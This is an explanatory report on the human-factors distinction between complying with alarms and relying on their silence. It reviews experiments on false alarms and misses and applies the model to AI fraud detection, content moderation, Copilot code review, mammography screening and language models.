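# Acting on AI flags and trusting AI silence: the compliance-reliance distinction in fraud detection, content moderation, code review and language models

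## Alarms, silence and the two ways people respond to them

The compliance-reliance distinction comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and describes two ways a warning system changes what its users do. Compliance is acting because the alarm has sounded, and reliance is holding back because it has not. A nurse who hurries to a bed when the heart monitor beeps is complying. She is relying on the monitor when she stays with other patients because it has not beeped. Researchers developed the idea using simulated factories and cockpits. Software that flags suspicious payments, abusive posts or faulty code puts its users in a similar position, since it marks some cases and leaves the rest unmarked.

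### A hazard, a detector and four outcomes

The simplest warning system has two states, alarm on and alarm off. Douer and Meyer (2019) say in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that such binary systems are also the most widely used decision aid, and they mention flight decks, industrial control rooms, vehicles and medical equipment.

Joachim Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, uses the example of a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which mixes air with fuel for the engine. Moisture can freeze there and block the flow, and even a small amount of ice can reduce engine power, according to *Breaking the Ice* (Hoffmann, 2023), an article in a US Federal Aviation Administration safety magazine. To melt the ice, the pilot pulls a knob to turn on carburettor heat, which draws warm air into the engine but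 slightly reduces its power while the heat is on. A pilot can also notice ice without a detector, from falling engine speed or from roughness and vibration.

One detector sold for this hazard, made by ARP, has a light source and a sensor in the carburettor throat, and turns on a red lamp in the cockpit when ice or frost blocks the beam. A detector like this converts how much of the beam is blocked into a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the threshold, the reading that triggers the alarm. If harmless conditions sometimes give the same reading as dangerous ones, no threshold will avoid every error. An alarm is a hit if the hazard is present and a false alarm if it isn't, while silence is a miss if the hazard is present and correct if it isn't.

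Lowering an alert's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a simulated collision alert for 80 passing aircraft, 46 of them on a conflicting course. At a neutral threshold, the alert caught 36 of the conflicts, missed 10, and sounded falsely for 10 of the 34 harmless aircraft. At a lower threshold, it caught 42 and missed 4, but false alarms rose to 16. Only a detector that better separates dangerous from harmless cases can reduce both kinds of error at once. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually set the threshold low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm.

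### Compliance and reliance in Meyer's work

The terms compliance and reliance go back to an experiment in Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students did a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production process, with help from a binary warning indicator. Meyer varied how valid the warnings were and how close the indicator was to the information the students had to judge. The students adjusted only partly to the warnings' validity and kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment. Invalid warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information being judged. The results suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance.

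His 2004 paper built a general analysis around that division. In the carburettor case, compliance is the degree to which the lit lamp makes the pilot act as if there were ice, normally by applying heat. Reliance is the degree to which the unlit lamp makes the pilot leave the heat off and stop looking for ice.

Compliance and reliance both involve attention as well as action. Douer and Meyer describe a compliant operator as quickly switching attention to the alarm and starting to respond. A reliant operator attends to other tasks and counts on the system to interrupt if something goes wrong. Reliance is much harder to observe than compliance because it consists of checks that nobody made. Most of the time saved also comes from reliance, because a pilot who keeps watching for ice exactly as before gains a backup in the detector but no free time.

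### What an alarm and a silence are worth as evidence

How much a user should trust an alarm or silence depends on how often each is right. For alarms, this is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases in which the hazard is present. For silence, it is the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent cases in which the hazard is absent.

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

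NPV = correct silences / (correct silences + misses)

A hypothetical detector screens 10,000 cases, 100 of which contain a hazard. It catches 90 of the hazards and raises 198 false alarms.

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Silence | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 90/288, or 31%, so more than two alarms in three are false. The detector goes off for 90% of hazards and only 2% of harmless cases, but harmless cases outnumber hazards by 99 to 1, so it produces 198 false alarms and 90 true ones. The NPV is 9,702/9,712, or 99.9%.

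The detector has an NPV of 99.9% but misses 10 of the 100 hazards. The NPV is the chance that a particular silent case is harmless, while the share of hazards missed, one in ten here, is the chance that a particular hazard will pass unnoticed. When hazards are rare, the NPV is high almost regardless of the detector's quality. A broken alarm that never sounded would have an NPV of 99% on these 10,000 cases even though it would miss every hazard.

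A detector's predictive values therefore depend on the setting in which it is used. In an experiment by Douer and Meyer, a simulated quality-control indicator caught 87% of defective items and wrongly marked 13% of intact ones. Since 40% of the items were defective, its PPV was 82% and its NPV 91%. If only 1% had been defective, the same indicator would have had a PPV of about 6% and an NPV above 99.8%. Many real hazards are rare, and Wickens and Colcombe report that in some air traffic control systems well over half of the conflict alarms may be false.

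Lowering the alarm threshold gives users a reason to comply less and rely more. In the collision-alert experiments, it reduced the PPV from 78% to 72% and raised the NPV from 71% to 82%.

### What a rational user would do

Meyer's analysis is partly normative, meaning that it describes how an ideally rational user would respond. Such a user's compliance should follow the PPV, and their reliance should follow the NPV. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a hazard is the PPV, however often the system's silences are correct. When the system is silent, the chance of a hazard is 1 − NPV, and the system's record of false alarms does not affect it.

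Whether to act depends on how much harm each kind of error does as well as on the chance of a hazard, so a low PPV is not in itself a reason to disregard a system. Suppose that leaving a hazard alone does 20 times as much harm as acting needlessly. Acting is then the better choice whenever the chance of a hazard is above 1 in 21 (just under 5%). In the 10,000-case example, that chance is 1% before the detector has run, 31% after an alarm and 0.1% after silence. A user with no other information should therefore act on every alarm, though most are false, and leave the silent cases alone. If leaving a hazard alone were only twice as harmful as acting needlessly, the threshold would rise to 1 in 3, and the same user should ignore every alarm.

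Users often have evidence of their own, such as an engine that feels rough. The alarm should change how much of that evidence they need before acting. Douer and Meyer describe this using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under noise. Their 60 student participants used the length of a rectangle to judge whether an item was intact or defective. They earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. Without the indicator, the best rule was to reject any item whose length was more typical of defective items than of intact ones.

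With the 87% indicator, the best rule depends on the colour of the light. After a red light, the student should reject an item even if its length is up to nearly seven times more typical of intact items. After a green light, the student should reject it only if its length is at least nearly seven times more typical of defective items. In this account, compliance and reliance are the shifts away from the unaided rule after red and green lights respectively.

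The students shifted in the right direction but often not far enough. Those who were poor at telling the rectangles apart and had the good indicator put only about half the optimal distance between their two cutoffs. They would have been more accurate if they had followed the indicator every time. So the normative claim is a standard for judging behaviour, and people can depart from it in several ways. Researchers have run separate experiments on one of these, a loss of trust in silence after false alarms.

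### Why the comparison is with the unaided person

Both definitions require the system to change what people do. Hoffmann recommends carburettor heat during descents as good practice, whether or not there are signs of ice. If the lamp comes on while a pilot who follows that advice is descending, the heat is already on, so the lamp has produced no compliance. Similarly, a pilot who has never worried about ice, and still doesn't after getting a detector, is not relying on it. To find out what a system has changed, a researcher needs to know what people would have done without it in the same or closely similar cases.

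Compliance = rate of action on flagged cases − rate of action on such cases without the aid

Reliance = rate of action on silent cases without the aid − rate of action on silent cases

Another invented example shows why this baseline is needed. An inspector with a flagging tool opens 80% of the flagged files and 4% of the unflagged ones, a gap of 76 percentage points. Without the tool, the inspector would have opened 30% of the files it flags, because many of them look odd anyway, and 10% of the others. Compliance is therefore 50 points (80 minus 30) and reliance is 6 points (10 minus 4). The remaining 20 points come from the inspector's own judgement and would exist without the tool. A study that compares only flagged with unflagged cases measures the total and cannot separate the three parts.

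Comparing behaviour with the baseline also reveals responses other than compliance and reliance. A flag may irritate people into acting less than they would have without it ("reactance"), and a system that prompts action on some cases may make people act more on the rest ("spillover"). *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009) proposes that these two, with compliance and reliance, form an exhaustive set of responses, and gives statistical measures for each. It used data from a large reminder system for preventing further illness in heart patients. The physicians complied with the reminders, but the study found no evidence of reliance. Counting how often they followed reminders would have measured only compliance.

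### The same words in AI research

Much research on AI uses "reliance" more broadly. In 2004 *Human Factors* published both Meyer's analysis and *Trust in automation*, a review that uses the word to mean dependence on automation in general. Later work on AI advice adopted the broad sense. In this literature, people rely on an AI system when they adopt its advice, over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI recommendations, found that researchers still define and measure the central concepts in different ways. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also counts it as over-reliance to delegate a task to a system when that is undesirable, and gives the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code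 from a language model despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

Over-reliance in the broad AI sense covers two different errors in responding to alarms. Imagine two doctors using a system that marks scans as suspicious or clear. One accepts a false alarm and orders a needless biopsy, while the other accepts a miss and sends a sick patient home. In Meyer's terms, the first is an error of compliance and the second an error of reliance. The obvious remedy for one makes the other worse. For example, raising the threshold for marking a scan as suspicious would spare some patients a biopsy but send more sick patients home.

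The meaning of "compliance" has shifted as well. *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) extended both definitions in a study of explainable AI, which shows users something of how it reached an output. Participants screened pictures for obesity or drowsiness. In the reliance condition, they looked at a picture and chose whether to leave the decision to the AI before seeing any answer from it. In the compliance condition, they saw the AI's answer and accepted or rejected it. Under this scheme, accepting either "drowsy" or "awake" counts as compliance, whereas Meyer's terms would separate the two.

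From here on, this report uses these terms in Meyer's sense. A flag is any output that marks a case as needing attention or action, and the classic example is an alarm. Silence is the absence of a flag on a case, whatever the reason, and an AI system may leave a case unflagged for several reasons. Compliance is how much a flag makes a person act as if the hazard were present, and reliance is how much silence makes a person refrain from acting or checking. Both are relative to what that person would do unaided. Adopting a system's recommendation is called advice acceptance here, even where researchers call it reliance.

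## Whether false alarms also weaken trust in silence

Suppose a smoke detector goes off whenever somebody makes toast. Its owner has good reason to doubt the alarms but not the silence, since an oversensitive detector is less likely to miss a fire. The owner might still decide that the detector is useless and go back to checking the kitchen before bed. Experiments on this question have looked for three patterns.

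| Pattern | More false alarms reduce | More misses reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | compliance | reliance |
| Mutual influence | compliance and reliance | compliance and reliance |
| Asymmetry | compliance and reliance | reliance only |

Meyer's normative analysis prescribes that compliance and reliance be independent. Asymmetry would be the most awkward pattern for designers, who tend to accept extra false alarms to avoid misses. If false alarms also make people check when the system is silent, that checking uses up some of the time the system was meant to save.

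### Tracking a target while watching a gauge

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures. When the aids were unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse handling of the failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent".

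Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) report in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that false alarms had seemed to reduce reliance as well as compliance, but that the measures of the other tasks were too insensitive to settle the matter. They describe a similar hint from an eye-tracking study, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other work, an effect expected from misses rather than false alarms if compliance and reliance are independent.

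Dixon and colleagues therefore ran a more sensitive experiment, published in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

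One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded for all 40 failures and for 32 of the 40 normal trials, so its PPV was 56% and its NPV 100%. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but caught only 8 of the 40 failures, so its PPV was 100% and its NPV 56%. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

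Looking at the gauge took attention away from the joystick, so higher tracking error in the opening seconds of a trial, before any failure or alarm, indicated less reliance on the aid. Tracking error averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 with the miss-prone aid, and no more than 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked clearly worse than those with the perfect aid. Both of these aids caught every failure, so students with the false-alarm-prone aid were apparently watching the gauge when they didn't need to.

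Misses had no matching effect on compliance. After a true alarm, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds and were also worse at telling failures from normal trials than students who had no aid.

Two details complicate the result. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with its correct silences 92% of the time, against 93% for the perfect aid, so they lost the freedom to look elsewhere but their final answers hardly changed. That aid also sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so silence early in a trial usually meant only that the alarm had not come yet. Students may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the alarm quickly. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation and point out that students responded to the alarm more slowly, not faster,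 which counts against it but doesn't rule it out.

### Results from image searches

Two picture-search studies found that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, but they differ on whether misses also reduce compliance. In Rice's *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), participants looked for weapons in aerial photographs with an aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses and was between 55% and 100% reliable. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses did the reverse. Both of the smaller effects were statistically significant, so each kind of error affected both responses. Rice and McCarley's *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011) found that false alarms lowered both responses in a target-detection task, but misses lowered only reliance.

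The studies that found asymmetry shared a weakness in that they compared a poor signal with a perfect one. In the tracking experiment, for example, each unreliable aid had one predictive value of 56% and another of 100%. People may notice this contrast far more easily than a difference between two signals that are both sometimes wrong, as they are with most real detectors.

### Measuring the shift in a person's criterion

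Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, addressed this objection by using aids that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students saw blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and decided whether each grid contained a 3. Half the grids did. In trials with cues, a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" appeared two seconds before the image. Each student did 40 trials without cues and 100 with them, then repeated the sequence. They gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and found out after each trial whether they had been right.

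The unaided blocks supplied the baseline for measuring compliance and reliance. The researchers used the response criterion from signal detection theory, which is how much evidence a person needs before saying that a target is present. They calculated it from the student's own hits and false alarms, as distinct from those of the aid:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A lower c means a greater readiness to say "target". The two responses are then shifts in c:

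Compliance = c without cues − c after a red cue

Reliance = c after a green cue − c without cues

Suppose a student without cues reports 70% of the targets and wrongly reports a target in 30% of the other images. Her criterion, c, is 0. After red cues, the rates rise to 90% and 60%, so c is −0.77 and compliance is 0.77. After green cues, they fall to 50% and 10%, so c and reliance are both 0.64. If she ignored the cues, compliance and reliance would both be zero.

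This measure also removes the part of the gap between red and green cues that comes from the student's own judgement, because it treats images with and without a target separately.

Two of the experiment's four groups tested whether misses affect compliance. The PPV was 90% in both, while the NPV was 75% in one and 95% in the other. Both groups complied, and the difference between them was not significant. With 30 students in the comparison, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

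For the other two groups, the NPV stayed at 90% while the PPV was 75% or 95%. Students relied on green cues when the PPV was 95%, but at 75% their reliance was not distinguishable from zero, even though a green cue was equally trustworthy in both groups and should have moved the criterion equally far. The difference between the groups was significant (p = .004), and there was no sign that it changed between the first aided block and the second.

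The students who did not rely on green cues had an aid that was slightly better at finding targets. The predictive values and the 50% target rate imply that it missed about 4 targets per 100 images, while the other aid missed about 5. But it raised far more false alarms, about 15 per 100 images against 2. In a fuller analysis of the experiment, the same researchers also found this asymmetry in response times, but not in the students' ratings of their own confidence.

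Distrust also lowered accuracy. Students in all four groups would have done better if they had simply repeated the cue. Those whose aid had a predictive value of 75% on one side did no better with cues in the last block than without them in the block before.

### Why false alarms might do more damage

One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. A false alarm interrupts them and they can see at once that it was wrong, but they may learn of a miss late or never. Dixon and colleagues suggest that these noticeable errors could lower a person's opinion of the whole system, largely regardless of which kind of error it makes. Rice and McCarley's work gives this explanation some support, because the asymmetry shrank when their aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages.

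Wiczorek and colleagues made wrong green cues as visible as wrong red ones by showing both cues on the screen and giving feedback after every trial. The asymmetry still appeared, which is evidence against the simple version of the explanation. People might still pay more attention to a red cue than to a green one and remember the red cue's failures better, but this version is much harder to test because it doesn't depend on what is on the screen.

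Another explanation is that people who are more afraid of missing something than of acting needlessly may stop relying on silence as soon as anything makes them doubt the system. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which reliance fell more easily than compliance. Reliance dropped by about a quarter when NPV fell from 98% to 93%, but PPV had to fall from 90% to 70% before compliance dropped by as much.

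Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tried to separate the two explanations by changing how dangerous the task seemed. Their 72 students did a similar search for a 3, but saw each grid for only one second and could then give up 2 points to look again for three seconds. Half believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the others believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points for right and wrong answers were the same under both descriptions.

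With a false-alarm-prone aid (PPV 60%, NPV 80%), students often looked again after "no target" cues as well as "target" cues in the cancer version, but much less in the tissue version. Perceived risk made no such difference with the other aids. Even when PPV and NPV were both 80%, students checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, as they would if they feared missing something. Wiczorek and Meyer favour that explanation but don't regard the question as settled. The extra checking also occurred in the tissue version, where neither answer was supposed to be more dangerous than the other. It may be partly because being sure that a blurred grid contains no 3 is harder than spotting one.

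### Evidence that the responses can stay separate

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 88 participants did a simulated flight task with a secondary signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others. False alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses affected reliance but not compliance.

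The study also used mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third, to see whether trust explained these effects. Lower trust helped explain the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured trust playing no role in the effect of misses on reliance. Chancey and Handley conclude, contrary to earlier proposals, that compliance and reliance do not express two kinds of trust. People might check more after misses because they have learned that they need to, whatever they feel about the system.

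In the high-risk group, false alarms were linked to reliance through the component of trust that concerns how the system works. Wiczorek and Meyer likewise found the most re-checking when the false-alarm-prone aid came with a high-risk description. Higher stakes may make false alarms weaken trust in silence too, although neither experiment firmly establishes this.

Wickens and Colcombe's test of a collision alert shows another limit. When they lowered the alert's threshold, the student pilots' average tracking error fell from 274 to 245, which they take as a sign of greater reliance. The NPV had risen by more than the PPV had fallen, so the gain from fewer misses could easily have outweighed any harm from false alarms. They warn against expecting the same benefit where hazards are very rare and most alarms are false.

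Averages can also hide large differences between people. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 students 100 trials with a threat detector whose PPV was 70% and whose NPV was 84%. When the detector was silent, students accepted this without checking the photographs themselves 44% of the time in the first quarter of the experiment and 65% in the last. By then, 20 students almost always accepted silence unchecked and 6 almost never did. About 15 almost always followed alarms unchecked, and about 15 almost never did. The study had no unaided baseline, so these rates are not directly comparable with criterion shifts. They do suggest that a PPV around 70% need not destroy reliance, particularly when people have another task to do and time to learn how the system behaves.

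### Screeners and AI aids

Most of the participants in these experiments were students with little at stake. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, studied professional airport screeners using automated explosives detection. Their compliance depended on the probability that a bag that set off an alarm contained a target. Huegli recommends giving screeners clear instructions when that probability is below 50%. The compliance finding confirms with trained users the less disputed half of the theory, that false alarms reduce compliance, but leaves open how false alarms affect their trust in the system when it raises no alarm.

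A more recent experiment comes closer to that question. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 graduate students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of luggage, with an automated aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. In interviews, students with the 70% aid said they felt compelled to check every "safe" image carefully. They also rejected a mode in which the system hid the "safe" images, which would have forced them to rely on it. Students with the 90% aid were willing to let the system hide those images.

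Students may have distrusted the 70% aid's silence because half of its "danger" messages were false, or because it missed 30% of the forbidden items. The interviews fit both explanations equally well, and the second is simpler. Zhou changed both error rates together and had only six students at each level of reliability. A proper test would vary the share of flags that are correct (PPV) while holding constant the share of unflagged cases that are actually clear (NPV). It would then compare how often people check unflagged cases with how often they would check them without the aid.

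The laboratory evidence leans towards asymmetry, though at least one substantial result contradicts it. It supports the tentative prediction that users of an AI tool that raises many false flags will respond less to the flags and may also go back to checking the cases it leaves unflagged, even if it rarely misses anything. The effect should be more likely where a miss would be serious.

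## When an AI system's silence means something

In most laboratory studies of alarms, participants could assume that the aid had checked every case, but users of AI systems often can't. A payment may raise no alert because the bank's software classified it as safe or because the software never checked it, and the customer can't tell which.

### Five conditions for the alarm model

Meyer's analysis applies to an AI system if the hazard and the unit of judgement are defined, the system examines every unit, people have a default action when it flags nothing, and people eventually discover its misses.

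Nobody can sort a system's outputs into hits and errors until the hazard is defined. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, an AI reviewer called Copilot code review comments on pull requests. These are proposed changes that somebody normally checks before they join the main program. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that developers who close one of these comments can now mark it "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". "Incorrect" suggests a false alarm, but "Won't fix" could mean that the comment was trivial or that the team had no time. A team that has never agreed which faults matter can't calculate a PPV from these labels.

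The unit of judgement also affects the count. Suppose a pull request changes ten files, the third file contains a fault, and the AI comments on a harmless line in the seventh. This is a hit if we count by pull request, because a faulty request received a flag, but it is one false alarm and one miss if we count by file.

If a system doesn't check an item, its silence about that item is no evidence of whether the hazard is present. According to the US Department of Justice, TD Bank intentionally excluded most cheque activity, all domestic automated clearing-house transactions (a type of electronic bank transfer) and many other transaction types from its automated monitoring. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

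What silence means in practice depends on the default action. Suppose a tool marks some insurance claims as doubtful, and clerks must pay or refuse every claim. If the office rule is to pay unmarked claims, a clerk who pays one without looking is relying on the tool's silence. If there is no rule, some clerks will pay unmarked claims and others will ask for receipts. It is then unclear what counts as not acting, so there is no obvious way to measure reliance.

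Finally, if misses never come to light, nobody can estimate the negative predictive value (NPV), and nothing corrects users who trust silence too much. Patterson and Kunar (2024) point out in *The message matters* that a radiologist learns of a missed cancer only if the woman develops symptoms between routine screenings. Similarly, developers can attach feedback labels only to the comments Copilot makes, so the labels record false alarms but not missed faults. GitHub also tests its reviewer against known faults, according to its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Such tests can reveal misses, but only for the kinds of fault they include.

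A system can fit the compliance half of the model without fitting the reliance half. Calculating a PPV requires only a defined hazard, a defined unit and a check on the flagged cases, so researchers can often study compliance even where silence is hard to interpret. Calculating an NPV also requires that the system examined the silent cases and that somebody can find the hazards it missed.

The table sets out how the model applies to four uses of AI.

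| Use | Hazard | Flag | Silence | Default action | How misses surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | A payment that the account holder did not authorise or made because of a deception | A block or an alert | A payment with no alert | The payment goes through | The customer notices and reports it |
| Content moderation | A post that breaks the platform's rules | Removal, a label or a place in a moderator's queue | A post with no flag | The post stays up | Users report it or an audit finds it |
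| Code review | A fault in a proposed change | A comment on the change | A change with no comments | Developers merge the change | A test fails or the program later goes wrong |
| Language models | A false or harmful answer | A refusal or an uncertainty warning | An answer with no warning | The reader uses the answer | The reader checks it elsewhere or sees the consequences |

Language models fit least well, partly because a single answer can contain many claims and has no obvious unit of judgement.

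### Why a case may have no flag

An AI system may be silent for five main reasons. It may have examined the case and judged it clear, or given it a score just under the threshold. It may never have examined the case, or it may have abstained from judging it. Or it may have produced a flag that a fault or a rule kept from the user. Silence is evidence that the hazard is absent only if the system completed its examination and the score was below the threshold.

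How strongly silence supports that inference depends on the score, which users often can't see. The hypothetical detector that screened 10,000 cases stayed silent on 9,712, including 10 hazards. Suppose 200 of those cases scored just under the threshold and included 6 of the 10 hazards. The chance of a hazard would be 3% in that group and about 0.04% in the other 9,512. For a user who sees only silence, the chance is the overall figure of 0.1%. A user who could see the scores would have good reason to check the 200, since each is three times as likely to be a hazard as the average case was before screening.

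In code review, an AI system can leave something unexamined for many ordinary reasons. GitHub's documentation lists file types that Copilot skips, including log files and the files that record which outside software a program uses. Copilot reviews a pull request only once and ignores later changes unless somebody changes the settings or asks for another review. Reviews also stop when the relevant budget runs out. Until August 2026, Copilot could not review pull requests with more than 300 files or 20,000 lines of code.

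The meaning of silence can also change without any visible sign. When GitHub launched Code Quality in July 2026, switching it on also set up automatic Copilot reviews. GitHub turned those reviews off in August after users objected (GitHub, 2026). In an affected project, a change without comments had probably been reviewed by Copilot in July but might not have been in late August, and a developer who looked only for comments could easily have missed the difference.

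In some systems, silence means that the software could not classify a case confidently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied one such system at 12 German screening sites. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" and selected the most suspicious for an alert. It gave the uncertain ones neither, so the lack of a tag was a third output that deferred to the radiologists, not an all-clear. In the group of 260,739 women whose radiologists used the software, it tagged 59% of examinations normal and selected 1.5% for an alert, so about 39% received neither.

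The same software also held back some alerts on purpose. Radiologists first read the images without an alert, and the software showed one only if they found nothing suspicious. It selected 3,959 examinations in this group for an alert but displayed only 2,233. Holding back an alert in this way does little harm, because the radiologist has already noticed something.

Other suppressed flags could hide a problem. WordPress VIP's *Bot feedback and messages* describes a code-review bot that keeps no more than 100 active comments on a pull request. Once it reaches that limit, the lack of a comment on another line is weak evidence that the line is sound. If the bot has trouble communicating with GitHub, however, it posts a message that reports the error and tells the developer to contact a human.

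### How unexamined cases reduce the value of silence

Users often know that a system skips some cases but not how many. Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a hazard in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. Let p be the share of all cases that contain a hazard and u the share that the system never examines. Among the cases it does examine, let m be the share of hazards it misses and s the share of harmless cases it leaves silent. If the unexamined cases are no more dangerous than the others, then:

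P(hazard | silence) = p[u + (1 − u)m] / {p[u + (1 − u)m] + (1 − p)[u + (1 − u)s]}

The term u appears on its own because an unexamined case is always silent, whether or not it contains a hazard.

The 10,000-case detector had p = 1%, m = 10% and s = 98%. If it examines every case, the chance of a hazard after silence is 0.10%. If it skips 2,000 cases at random, those contain about 20 of the 100 hazards, and it misses about 8 of the other 80. That leaves about 28 hazards among roughly 9,770 silent cases, or 0.29%.

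| Share never examined | Chance of a hazard after silence | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 99.90% |
| 20% | 0.29% | 99.71% |
| 50% | 0.56% | 99.44% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 99.00% |

Skipping a fifth of the cases nearly triples the risk that a silent case contains a hazard, even though the NPV barely falls. This can change what a user should do. If overlooking a hazard does 500 times as much harm as a needless check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a hazard is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. The user should then check silent cases if the system skips a fifth of all cases, but not if it examines them all.

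A user who doesn't know u, the share of cases the system left unexamined, can use its expected value in the formula. If the user thinks the system is equally likely to have examined every case or only half of them, that value is 25%, which puts the chance of a hazard at 0.33%.

The actual risk may be higher, because the cases a system skips may be more dangerous than the rest. If half of the 100 hazards were in the unexamined fifth, the chance of a hazard after silence would be 0.56%, the same as if the system had skipped half of all cases at random. This is a particular danger with fraud and other crimes, because offenders can exploit a gap in the monitoring once they discover it. The Department of Justice says TD Bank's failures enabled three money-laundering networks to move more than $670 million through its accounts.

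### Individual and organisational reliance

A person who relies on silence still has the case in front of them and could check it. An organisation can also rely on silence by deciding that nobody will look at unflagged cases, as banks and social media platforms usually do with payments and posts.

The German screening study shows both kinds. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. Individual radiologists' reliance on the tag may explain some of that difference, but the tagged images were probably also easier to read. The study had no reading times from the control group, so it can't separate the two explanations.

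Eisemann and colleagues then modelled what would happen if nobody read the examinations the AI tagged as normal. The reading workload would fall by 57%. Radiologists using AI had found 17.6% more cancers per woman screened than the control group, after statistical adjustment. In the model, this advantage fell to 16.7%, and 15% fewer women would be called back for tests than in the control group.

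Radiologists using the software had found 20 cancers among the examinations it tagged normal, after calling back 1,905 women, or about 95 for each cancer. An organisation might reasonably decide that this checking was no longer worthwhile. However, the 20 cancers include only those the radiologists noticed. Any that both the software and the radiologists missed would come to light later, and the researchers say a follow-up of two to three years is needed to see how the programme affects cancers found between screenings.

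When an organisation has people review only the cases its AI system flags, no individual decides whether to rely on the system's silence. Experiments suggest that false alarms can make people go back to checking unflagged cases, but moderators who see only flagged posts cannot do this. They can respond only by taking flags less seriously. Managers would have to restart the checking, for example by randomly auditing unflagged posts. The baseline for comparison also changes, from what a person would do without the system to the procedure the system replaced.

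GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. It is only advice by default, but administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number a project requires. If a project requires only one, a change could be added to the main program without a second person having read it. Administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain files, and later changes to the pull request cancel the approval.

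The UK's Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot reviews are meant to support its existing peer review. Human reviewers can still catch what Copilot misses, though they may look less carefully when Copilot flags nothing.

### "Nothing found" compared with no message

An explicit all-clear shows that the system examined the case, which is useful if the system skips some cases. It could also make people less careful than silence would, even when both carry the same information.

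Patterson and Kunar tested this second possibility in four experiments with 152 people, who searched 300 mammograms for cancer. A simulated aid flagged 20 of the 30 images with cancer and 90 of the 270 without, so its PPV was 18% and its NPV 95%. Unflagged images had no message in two experiments and came with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other two. Participants saw examples of every type of trial beforehand, including a cancer that the aid had not flagged, so these messages gave them no more information than the absence of a flag.

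Participants nevertheless missed more cancers when every image had a message. The difference in misses between unflagged and flagged cancers was also larger. Participants missed the fewest cancers when flagged images showed "Cancer Present" and the rest showed nothing, and this version did not produce more false alarms than the others. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing it in clinics.

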